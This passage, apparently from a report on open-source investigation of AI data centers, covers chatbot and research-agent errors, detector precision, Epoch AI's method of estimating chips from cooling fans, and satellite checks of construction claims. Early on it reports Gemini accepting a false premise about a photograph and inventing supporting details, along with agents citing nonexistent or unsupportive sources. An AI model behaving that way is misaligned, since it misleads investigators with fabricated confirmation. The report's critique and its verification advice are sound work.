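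More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot found the wrong page or no useful page. Once it had the right page, it almost always gave the right answer. That is encouraging for investigators who can give the tool documents they already have. Search errors may be more common when they are looking for a county permit or a Vietnamese customs entry, because BBC stories are among the easiest things to find on the web.

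The wording of a question also affects accuracy. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to their questions, chatbots' scores fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the chatbot most prone to this error accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions*, by staff of the human rights group WITNESS, gives another example. Google's Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the question was neutral, but when asked to confirm that the same photograph showed the Los Angeles fires, it agreed and invented supporting details.

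A test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, seems to contradict this. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how the testers put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, and did so better than the search engines, according to *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026). The AI summaries above search results did worse. The most likely reason for the different result is that well-known propaganda has published rebuttals for a chatbot to find. An investigator's own mistake has none, so someone who asks when a company "shipped" 5,000 servers that it had only ordered may well get a date.

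Rumors planted online are another hazard. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers invented ten topics and posted them online, and AI search tools picked up nine of them.

AI tools can also give outdated information. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current. An investigator who asks whether a chip needs an export license could easily get last year's rule, so the investigator should include the shipment date in the question and use the answer to find the text of the rule in force on that date.

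### Letting an agent do the research

Unlike a search tool, a research agent breaks a question into parts, runs dozens of searches, opens the pages and writes a report with a link beside each claim. This can replace days of reading, but it also produces more citations than most people will check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that Google's agent cited an average of 113 web addresses per question in tests.

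The researchers tested about 23,000 web addresses that ten models and agents, mostly from 2025, had cited in one set of reports. Depending on the model, between 3% and 13% of the addresses neither opened nor appeared in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. These had probably never existed, though the archive may have missed a few real pages. Google's agent had the highest rate, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's had 3.5%. When three newer models could use a simple program to test each link, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%.

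AI tools can cite working, relevant pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions and checked each cited claim against its page. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. Even at 77%, a report with 40 cited claims would contain about nine that its sources don't support.

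More searching made this worse. When the researchers raised the limit on an agent's tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The researchers suspect that an agent with more pages to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong source page.

Their method may overstate the problem. If a link came at the end of a passage, the software assigned it to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link, including sentences the agent may not have meant to source there. An AI judge did the grading, though people reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions to calibrate it. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on biomedical questions, found a much lower failure rate. One AI judge rated 16% of the genuine papers cited as not supporting the claim, and another rated 11% that way. Those judges read only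 titles and abstracts, and they counted partial support separately. The rate depends on the subject, the model and the definition of support, but even the lowest of these figures is too high for an investigator to publish an agent's claims without checking them.

Investigators can check an agent's claims faster by requiring it to copy out the exact passage behind each one. A text search then shows whether the passage is in the source, but a person still has to judge whether it means what the agent took it to mean. Using a second AI system for that judgment saves time but adds new errors, as when an AI fact-checker wrongly rejected DeepSeek's published training cost.

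### Translating and extracting records

Machine translation lets an investigator who can't read Chinese sort through thousands of Chinese tenders and pick out the few that deserve a specialist's time. The worst errors come from mistranslating short terms that change what a document means. In Chinese procurement notices, *zhaobiao* means inviting bids and *zhongbiao* means winning one. If a translation renders both as "tender notice," an investigator can mistake a request for bids for a purchase.

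Translation can also make unrelated companies appear to share a name. Different Chinese characters can have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet, so two companies may both become "Huaxing" in English. Investigators can avoid confusing them by keeping the original characters beside every translated name and matching companies by their registration numbers. A fluent reader should check any document that a finding depends on.

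AI tools can also miss local sources when they search across languages. In the BBC test by Suzgun and colleagues, the chatbots averaged 79% on questions in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. They wrote good Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, so they missed details found only in local reports. An investigator looking for a Malaysian warehouse or a Chinese laboratory should therefore tell the tool which local sites and registers to search, preferably in the local language.

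Extraction means turning scanned permits, invoices or customs forms into rows of a table. An investigator can then add up shipments or find all the companies that share a director, which would be impractical with 10,000 separate files. Typical errors are a misread digit, a lost decimal point or a number placed in the next column. They are hard to spot because the result still looks like a valid entry.

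Extraction errors can look like the wrongdoing an investigator is trying to find. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its first version's claim that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader asked about the numbers, a second look showed that the software had garbled the text as it read the PDF files. Missing spaces had broken genuine identifiers, and fragments of tables had been mistaken for references to nonexistent works. Software reading a customs database could similarly drop a digit from a real company's registration number, and the company would then match nothing in the register, just as a fictitious one would.

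Two easy checks catch many of these mistakes. An investigator can compare the sum of the extracted quantities with the total printed on the form, and can reread a random sample of rows against the scans. Whatever those checks show, the investigator should compare any row that suggests wrongdoing with the original.

### Sorting records and detecting buildings

An AI system can flag the relevant documents in a collection, such as the military tenders that CSET studies, and an image detector can flag buildings in much the same way. To know how far to trust the flags, an investigator needs to know the system's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall, which is the share of items it should flag that it does flag.

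- Precision = true flags ÷ all flags
- Recall = true flags ÷ all real cases

Suppose a region has 100,000 large buildings, of which 500 are data centers. A detector flags 95% of the data centers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. That sounds excellent, but it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Other buildings | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
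| All buildings | 1,470 | 98,530 | 100,000 |

Recall is 95%, but precision is 475 ÷ 1,470, or about 32%. About two in three flags are wrong because there are so many other buildings that 1% of them outnumber all the data centers. Overall accuracy is a useless measure for objects this rare. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the detector classifies 99% of buildings correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.5% correctly.

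The detector is still useful if someone checks its flags. At five minutes a building, reviewing 1,470 flags takes about 120 hours, while reviewing all 100,000 buildings would take more than 8,000. The harm comes from publishing the raw count, which is almost three times the actual number of data centers in the region. Reviewing the flags won't find the 25 data centers that the detector missed, because reviewers look only at flagged buildings.

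The same detector is more precise on a shorter list. Suppose the investigator first discards every building that is far from a large electrical substation, leaving 5,000 buildings that include 450 of the data centers. The detector would then return about 428 true flags and 46 false ones, for a precision of about 90%. But the first step would also discard 50 data centers, lowering overall recall to about 86%. The gain in precision may be smaller in practice, since factories and warehouses near substations probably look more like data centers than the average building does.

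These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. FAS describes automated detection of data centers as "primarily conceptual". Developers would need a large collection of labeled images to train a detector, and data centers are hard to tell from other industrial buildings. Measuring recall is also hard because it requires knowing about all the data centers in an area, and FAS notes that no single public database lists them. A test on known sites will probably overstate the detector's performance, since those sites tend to be the large and obvious ones.

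Detecting change is easier when the investigator already knows the site. Software compares two images of the same place and marks where they differ, so an analyst who follows 200 sites can look first at the ten where something has changed. The software will flag a new roof, but it may also flag longer winter shadows, a plowed field or a cloud. A person can usually dismiss these at a glance, but someone still has to check the sites where the software reports nothing from time to time.

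### The 37 sites

The gentic.news article *Satellite Data Reveals 37 New AI Data Center Sites Under Construction Globally*, which is labeled "AI-Generated," appears to be a case of machine error about data centers. It credits FAS with identifying 37 new sites in 12 countries, with a combined capacity of more than 48 gigawatts. It attributes seven of the sites to Google and places 18 in the United States.

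The FAS report that the article seems to describe contains no such count. Its two case studies cover a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It also warns that satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, as a worldwide count of new sites would require.

The article gives its source only as "FAS," without a title, so it could be referring to some other study. Whatever the source, the article's figures can't all be right. It says that the largest site has a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. Even if all 37 sites were that large, they would total 44.4 gigawatts, short of the 48 it reports. The breakdowns by country and by company do add up to 37, so checking only those would not reveal the error.

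According to a note at the end, the article draws on one "verified source", was checked against the site's database of more than 4,300 entities, and was edited by a named person. Such a database might confirm that FAS and Google exist, but not what FAS found. Searching the FAS report for the number 37 would have taken a minute. Without that step, other outlets and AI search tools could repeat the count as an FAS finding.

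### Whether analysts lose the skill

Some investigators worry that people who use these tools every day will lose their own skills. An analyst who always asks a model where a photograph comes from gets less practice at comparing ridgelines and shadows, and may eventually be unable to tell when the model is wrong. The Reuters Institute article cites the investigator Tal Hagin, who distinguishes using language models to "replace" human reasoning from using them to augment it. The article also objects that a chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question or the day someone asks it, whereas open-source investigation depends on steps that other people can repeat.

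Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, is more relaxed. Willison (2025) quotes him comparing the change to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one, which makes the job faster, but "you've got to check if your peaks are stiff at the end of it". For an investigator, checking means keeping a record of the model, the question and the answer, having a person review every finding, and linking each published claim to the original document or image.

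Publishing evidence that others can check is a good answer to the objection about repeatability. If an investigator publishes a photograph beside a satellite image of the same place, with coordinates, anyone can check the match, whether the idea came from a chatbot, a colleague or a guess.

Human review is a weaker answer to the worry about skill, because checking a location takes much the same ability as finding it. Review limits the risk only while the reviewers could have done the work themselves. Beginners can't easily learn to do that work from the tools, because the reasons a model gives may be invented, as Talreja and colleagues found. And as the tools improve, reviewers will see fewer mistakes and may stop looking carefully.

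An organization can guard against this by having its analysts do some cases by hand, and by adding known errors to the material they review to see how many they catch. These practices are useful even if the tools keep getting better, because a good tool can be withdrawn. OpenAI withdrew o4-mini-high within about two months of Bellingcat's finding that it was the best model for locating photographs, and its replacement was worse. A team that could no longer locate photographs by hand would have had to accept the decline, and might not have noticed it.

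## From a satellite image to an estimate of computing power

Epoch AI has developed a method for estimating a data center's chip capacity from its cooling fans, which outsiders can count even though they can't count the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formulas, so readers can see which numbers come from evidence and which from assumptions. AI tools help find documents, but the estimate often depends on a person who can tell one kind of cooling unit from another.

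### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or someone else's database, and rarely from a satellite image. Searching for one site can also turn up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, Epoch AI's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

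When a news report names only a county, the researchers look through free satellite images for large areas of freshly cleared land. They found one in Madison County, Mississippi, where the New York Times had reported that Amazon was building. Its buildings looked the same as those of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, which confirmed that the site was Amazon's. Comparison works well for companies that repeat a design. When it fails, the researchers use AI tools to search for a permit or other text that gives the address.

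The researchers distinguish a large AI data center from a warehouse or factory by looking for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. The generators are boxes that resemble the cooling units but have no visible fans. Substations are harder to recognize in China, where they are often indoors.

Cooling equipment is the most telling of these, though only at large sites. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility of about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, stands out because it fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs a large array of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have even one cooling tower. A facility of about 1 MW can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and one of about 0.1 MW fits in a 12-meter container.

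An image classifier built by Joshua Clymer had the same difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Four facilities is a very small sample, and they acknowledge that their 10 MW limit comes from this one analysis, but the physical explanation makes the limit believable.

Finding a data center doesn't show that it contains AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Epoch AI addresses this partly by focusing on very large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and partly by relying on what companies and journalists say about them.

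### Images sharp enough to count fans

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images in which each pixel is 10 meters across. These images can show when builders clear the land and put on a roof, but a cooling fan is smaller than one pixel. Epoch AI prefers images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less for counting fans.

Large fans are much easier to count in a satellite image than small ones. Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, have a few very big fans. Those at one Google site are 5.5 meters wide, or about 18 pixels across in an image with 30-centimeter pixels. Air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils, have many fans, each roughly a meter wide. Such a fan is only about three pixels across at 30 centimeters and two at 50, so an analyst may see the chiller but be unable to count its fans.

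A recent high-resolution satellite image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to FAS, and clouds can obscure the site. Epoch AI buys existing images and also pays for satellites to take new ones, but its page *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which covers one of the largest AI data centers in the world, lists only five high-resolution images. The researchers fill some of the gaps with free images and sometimes use drone video.

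### Permits and company statements

Backup generators burn diesel and pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit. The permit typically gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough to run the whole site in a power cut. If they have, the generators' combined capacity gives an estimate of the site's total power that doesn't depend on the fans.

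The largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that, according to Epoch AI, so the sum can be far too low. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Epoch AI often uses AI tools to locate and search local permit databases, then does some of the searching by hand to get the exact detail it needs.

Permits describe plans, which companies may change. Some local governments don't put permits online, and rules vary even more outside the United States. A satellite image is better evidence of what is there now, but it can't show a building before construction starts. Company reports, suppliers' websites and grid operators' announcements sometimes give a power figure directly.

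### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the amount of heat a building can get rid of indicates how much computing equipment it can run. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found how capacity varies with the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. It has separate models for chillers and cooling towers. With an estimate for one unit, the rest is arithmetic:

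- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a facility's total energy use to that of its computing equipment over some period. Epoch AI uses a "peak" version that compares the maximum power capacity of the facility with that of its computing equipment, since cooling needs the most power on hot days.

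Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. These values are reasonable, given that an industry survey found an average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more and Google reported 1.09 for 2025. But choosing 1.2 instead of 1.4 raises the IT power inferred from a facility's total power by 17%.

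Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can range from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions. FAS also points out that an analyst can count cooling towers in an image but can't tell how fast their fans are turning. The method therefore estimates how much computing a building could run, which may be more than it is running.

### From megawatts to chips

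Occasionally a company says what chips it has installed and how many. More often, Epoch AI has to infer the type from estimates of what the owner was buying, assuming that chips go into use about three months after their sale. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, for example, it assumes Nvidia's B200. It then calculates:

- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
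- Performance = number of chips × operations per second per chip
- H100-equivalents = performance ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The server overhead covers the parts of a server other than its AI chips, such as memory and ordinary processors. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Their product is 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a server with 72 B200 chips. Epoch AI uses the same figure for servers from other makers.

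Performance means the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the format in which Epoch AI believes developers do most frontier training. Nvidia's data sheets usually give speeds "with sparsity", which apply only when the chip can skip certain multiplications by zero. Ordinary work runs at half that speed at best, so the formula uses 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for the H100 instead of the advertised 3.958 × 10¹⁵.

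| Quantity | What Epoch AI sees or reads | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | Type and number of units, number and size of fans | These units perform like similar products |
| IT power | Sometimes a company's figure | The share of heat that comes from computing |
| Total power | Sometimes a permit or utility's figure | A peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4 |
| Type of chip | Occasionally a company's statement | The owner installed what it had recently bought |
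| Number of chips | Occasionally a company's statement | Power per chip, including overheads |
| H100-equivalents | Peak speeds on data sheets | The type and number of chips are right |

The assumed chip type can affect the estimate more than anything visible in the image. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page on a site in Nebraska, lists each of five buildings at 79 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of the first at 40,000 H100-equivalents, the third at 111,000 and the fifth, expected in 2028, at 401,000. The tenfold increase comes entirely from the newer, more efficient chips that Epoch AI expects Google to install. An analyst who counted every fan correctly but misjudged the chip generation by a few years could make a larger error than any introduced by the fan model.

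### One building at Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight similar buildings. A company called Crusoe develops the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW as the total power of one building. The formulas then give:

- IT power: 147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW
- Power per chip with overheads: 1.2 kilowatts × 1.74 = 2.09 kilowatts
- Number of chips: 105,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.09 ≈ 50,000

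Nvidia's data sheet for the GB200 NVL72 lists 720 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second per server with sparsity. Dividing by the server's 72 chips, and then by two to remove the gain from sparsity, gives 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip, or 2.53 times an H100. So 50,000 chips come to about 126,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists 127,000, which matches 700 full servers, or 50,400 chips.

Epoch AI judges that about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For this building, that means a range of 75 to 147 MW of IT power, 36,000 to 70,000 chips, and 91,000 to 178,000 H100-equivalents. (The top of the range matches the building's estimated total power of 147 MW only because both calculations happen to use 1.4.) About one estimate in five would fall outside such a range, which also assumes that the chips are B200s. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about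 130 MW. At that rate, and with Epoch AI's allowance for other IT equipment, a building with 105 MW of IT power would hold only about 71,000 H100s.

The 147 MW figure probably came from the chip count, or at least depends heavily on it, so using it to confirm the chip count would be circular. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that an analyst can get from a building's power to the number of chips inside it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that Crusoe had already disclosed that each building would have 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Applied in reverse to 50,400 chips, the formulas give 105.2 MW of IT power and 147.3 MW in total. Four such buildings would have 421 MW of IT power, exactly the figure in an earlier version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026).

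Other evidence gives better support. Epoch AI has six estimates of the building's total power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models, and they range from 139 to 190 MW. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW between them, or 103 MW each. Epoch AI lowered its estimate to match. Crusoe had given the same figure earlier. Oracle is Crusoe's customer and may have been repeating Crusoe's number, so the two companies count as independent sources only if Oracle took its own measurements.

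The power estimates are still useful for catching a common misreading. Nvidia's GB200 is a module that contains two B200 chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. A hundred thousand chips would need 209 MW of IT power, which is more than the highest of the six estimates for the whole building, including cooling. The correct count must therefore be 50,000 chips, unless all six estimates are badly wrong.

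### How well the method does

Epoch AI tested its cooling model on a building at Google's Omaha site with seven cooling towers, each with two fans. The model estimated their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 MW by standard industry conversions, so the two figures differ by less than 1%. Epoch AI's estimate was also nearly perfect in the one other case where it learned the true cooling capacity.

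These results validate only the first step. If the 210.5 MW of cooling served one building, the formula, with a typical overhead for Google, would give that building at least 175 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's page on the site lists 79 MW for the building. The towers may include a lot of spare capacity for hot days and breakdowns, or serve more than one building. Someone with only the image and the formula would have estimated more than twice as much computing power as Epoch AI now does.

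A second, more relevant test compares Epoch AI's cooling model with other estimates, such as those based on a known number of chips. Its results are between 77% and 118% of those values. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because the reference values are often estimates themselves and Epoch AI adjusted the model after seeing them, which reduced the largest error. A model nearly always fits the cases used to tune it better than it fits new ones. The claim that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 is therefore the safer guide.

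The worst published error came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, and its model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed the mistake because that was far too much for a building of that size. A misidentification that inflated the estimate by only 50% might have gone into the database unnoticed.

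The cooling model does not work for Amazon's standard data center, because the building has no obvious fans on the outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as companies pack more power into the same space, but there are many of them now.

Floor area is an alternative for buildings like these, since any aerial photograph shows roughly how big they are. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) trains a machine learning model on sites with known power capacity and uses it to estimate the capacity of other sites, mainly from floor area, with local climate among the other inputs. But a model trained on older data centers will probably underestimate the capacity of a new AI building, because the same floor area can now hold much more powerful equipment.

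Researchers disagree about which proxy is most reliable. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) ranks nine ways of estimating a site's power. It puts reported or validated figures first, then estimates from server racks and floor space, and uses the number of chips only when those are missing. Epoch AI considers a known chip count more reliable than its own cooling model. An outsider who has several proxies for a site would do well to make an estimate from each and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

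### Heim and Pilz's objection

According to the FAS study, Heim and Pilz objected that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. Krawec, who wrote the study, replies that although images can't show the chips, analysts can use them to independently verify visible equipment and construction progress, and to make broad estimates of capacity.

This reply concedes much of Heim and Pilz's argument. They are right about the type of chip, which Epoch AI gets from company statements and purchase estimates. They are also largely right about the number of chips, because no one can calculate it from megawatts without knowing the type. On power, they were talking about consumption, while Epoch AI estimates capacity. The remaining dispute is whether a rough estimate of capacity is useful.

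Krawec's main example is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW and the published capacity was 300 MW. The published figure is consistent with the estimates, but so is any other figure in that range, so a company with 300 MW could have claimed 450 MW without contradicting them.

Krawec also estimates the capacity of a new substation at Colossus by comparing it with an older one on the site. The local utility had marked the older substation as having 150 MW, although it was actually supplying 142 MW. The new one looked about the same size in an image from October 2025, so Krawec inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's plans, but it was not a blind test, because the utility had announced in May 2025 that xAI would receive another 150 MW that fall.

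How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on its use. An estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 can easily distinguish a 100 MW building from a one-gigawatt campus, and it could show that a company's "gigawatt" site has only a tenth of the cooling it needs. It would be much less useful for enforcing a limit. If a treaty capped buildings at 100,000 H100-equivalents, the estimate for one building at Abilene would range from just under the limit to almost twice the limit, and a government accused of a breach could point to the lower end.

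Images taken during construction may narrow the range somewhat. FAS notes that, before the roof goes on, the foundations can show how many rows of equipment a hall will have. An analyst can't order such an image later, so this works only if a satellite happened to take one before the roof was added.

### What heat could show

A finished building may stand half empty for months, so an estimate of capacity needs a date on which the equipment started working. Epoch AI currently infers this date from small signs. Its *Meta Eagle Mountain* regards two buildings at a Meta site in Utah as operational because cars were parked at the entrances and many fans showed "colored motion artifacts". A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning blade leaves a colored smear.

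When Epoch AI has no sign of when a building will open, it extrapolates from another building. In March 2026, the last building at Abilene looked about as finished as Building 3 had looked the previous September. Epoch AI estimated that Building 3 had needed seven more months, so it counted the last two buildings as operational from November 1. But the same page now lists Building 3 as opening in late May, eight months after September, which would move the date for the last two buildings to late November. Oracle has given no date. A quarter of the site's listed 1,019,000 H100-equivalents depends on this comparison.

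Thermal cameras might do better. They record infrared radiation, which an analyst can use to work out how hot a surface is. On March 30, 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal-imaging satellite with pixels as small as 3.5 meters. SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that such images can show when a data center starts up, often days or weeks before any announcement, and whether only part of a supposedly finished campus is drawing power.

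That claim is marketing, and the public evidence for it is thin. SatVu has released one image of an American data center in which some of the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards look active and others dormant. Payload, a space industry publication, reported that the image came from an earlier satellite, HotSat-1, before its camera failed. The site is a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. A Bitcoin mine is a reasonable substitute for an AI data center, since both are full of chips that run day and night, but one image can't show how often the method would be wrong. SatVu also says its monitoring works "regardless of weather", although clouds block thermal infrared.

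A warm roof is weak evidence by itself. Masley, a commentator who disputes claims that data centers heat the land around them, points out that data centers look hot from space partly because the sun heats any building. Comparisons are more informative. A working data center may stay at nearly the same temperature around the clock, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, while an empty one cools down at night. An analyst could also compare a new hall with an identical neighboring one known to be running.

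At a resolution of 3.5 meters, even one of Omaha's giant fans would cover less than two pixels in each direction. A thermal image could show which rows of cooling equipment are working, but investigators would still need ordinary high-resolution images to count the fans. To estimate megawatts from heat, they would also need thermal images of sites whose power use they already know. With that comparison, thermal images could partly answer Heim and Pilz's point about consumption, but analysts could not use them to identify the type of chip.

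### Who is using it, and for what

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity may not show who uses it. The chips at Abilene belong to Oracle, and outsiders know that OpenAI uses them because the companies have said so. Epoch AI lists the user of the Omaha site as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Google could equally be running its search engine there or renting the chips to customers. Several customers may also share one site in proportions that only the owner knows.

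The purpose of the computing is even harder to establish. By Epoch AI's figures, one Abilene building could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second at its peak. At 17% of that, the share calculated earlier for DeepSeek-V3, a training run would need 27 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. The operator could instead use the building for those 27 days to answer customers' questions. The building's fans and permits would be the same either way, and it would give off about the same amount of heat if the chips were equally busy.

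## Comparing announcements with what was built

Anyone can check whether a company is building on schedule, without counting chips, by comparing the date it announced with satellite photographs of the site. The comparison is often less conclusive than it sounds, because companies describe construction in words that are hard to prove wrong.

### What counts as a discrepancy

A discrepancy is a conflict between a specific, dated claim and a dated observation of the same thing. For example, a company might announce on June 1 that the roof of Building 2 is finished, while a photograph from June 10 shows the building without a roof. An announcement that "work is progressing well" is so vague that few photographs could contradict it.

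An image taken after a claim of completion is a better test of it than one taken before. If the photograph were from May 22, builders might have finished the roof in the ten days before the announcement. A finished roof rarely disappears, so if a later image shows the roof unfinished, it was probably unfinished when the announcement was made. An earlier image is enough to confirm a claim that work has started if it already shows digging.

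"Broken ground" is one of the hardest phrases to test. FAS calls it subjective and takes it to mean the first digging and preparation of the soil, which a company can do within days of getting the land. Officials also use the phrase at ceremonies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced "breaking ground" on a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi. A photograph of diggers would confirm that claim, but it would not show whether the project was years from opening or almost finished.

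The meaning of "phase" varies just as much. The department used "Phase 1" for the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt campus. On December 8, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that two buildings there were complete, for the first 200 MW, a fifth of the gigawatt announced at the ceremony. A photo caption described the first phase of the campus as complete. Both uses may be correct, since a developer can divide a project into phases however it likes, but a reader can't tell from the word whether the campus is on time.

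### A steel frame in Ajman

FAS made a detailed comparison of this kind for a data center in Ajman, UAE, using images from Google and the Sentinel-2 satellites. The developer is Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa. The design has 20 halls of 5 MW each.

| Date | What Khazna announced | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2024 | | The outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed ground |
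| October 15, 2024 | Ground "already broken"; completion in 15 months; in operation by the third quarter of 2025 | |
| April 3, 2025 | | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east |
| April 21, 2025 | Steel structures complete; "initial project phase" due in December 2026 | |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | | Pale material, probably concrete, over a dark foundation layer |
| August 22, 2025 | | Metal framework nearing completion, with foundations still exposed at the east end |
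| November 13, 2025 | | Much of the roof in place |

Khazna had broken ground, as it claimed. A sharper image taken a month later showed that the dark strip was the start of a paved road, so the visible work at that point was mostly a marked-out site and a road.

The claim about steel is more doubtful. FAS concludes that it does not appear to be accurate, mainly because of the April 3 image. That image was taken 18 days before the announcement, but it is hard to see how anyone could have finished the foundations and put up a frame of that size in that time. The later images are stronger evidence. If the steel had been complete on April 21, it would still have been there on May 28, but the metal framework was only nearing completion in August.

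FAS cautions that Khazna may have meant something other than the thin metal features visible from above when it referred to "steel structures." In the version published in TradeArabia's *Khazna breaks ground on two data centre facilities in Abu Dhabi*, the sentence about steel immediately goes on to mention the "initial project phase," so Khazna could have been describing the steel for only part of the building. The statement defined neither term. It was misleading on its most natural reading, but the images don't prove that it was false.

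The trade press would not have helped a reader notice any of this. MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* also carried the claim about steel and attributed it to Khazna.

In *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* (2024), Khazna gave a fifteen-month timeline, which would end in January 2026 if counted from October 2024, but also expected the center to be operating by the end of September 2025. Both could be correct if Khazna was counting from June 2024 or earlier, which is possible because FAS found construction yards on the site in May. Khazna could also have planned to switch on part of the building before finishing the rest.

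Either way, the schedule was very ambitious. According to FAS, most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. If that period began with the announcement in October 2024, the center would have opened between April 2026 and April 2027. Anyone could have made this calculation then and doubted the planned opening date without an image of the site.

By April 2025 Khazna had moved the date to December 2026, 15 months after the end of the original window. The TradeArabia text doesn't mention the earlier date. FAS considers the new date much more realistic, and in October S&P Global (2025) also expected the center to open in the second half of 2026. On December 8, 2026, Nagraj reported that Khazna was "set to deliver" it. Khazna may therefore meet the revised date, but the revised promise covers only an "initial project phase", whereas the first covered the whole facility.

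The original date, which Khazna gave in October 2024 for the following September, was an overoptimistic forecast rather than a false statement about the site. FAS suggests that companies may focus more on marketing when construction begins and adjust their estimates as it goes on.

### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to help power its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Here the useful comparison was between the number of turbines on the site and the number the company had permission to run. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that brings environmental cases, obtained photographs from a flight over the site in the spring of 2025. They showed 35 turbines.

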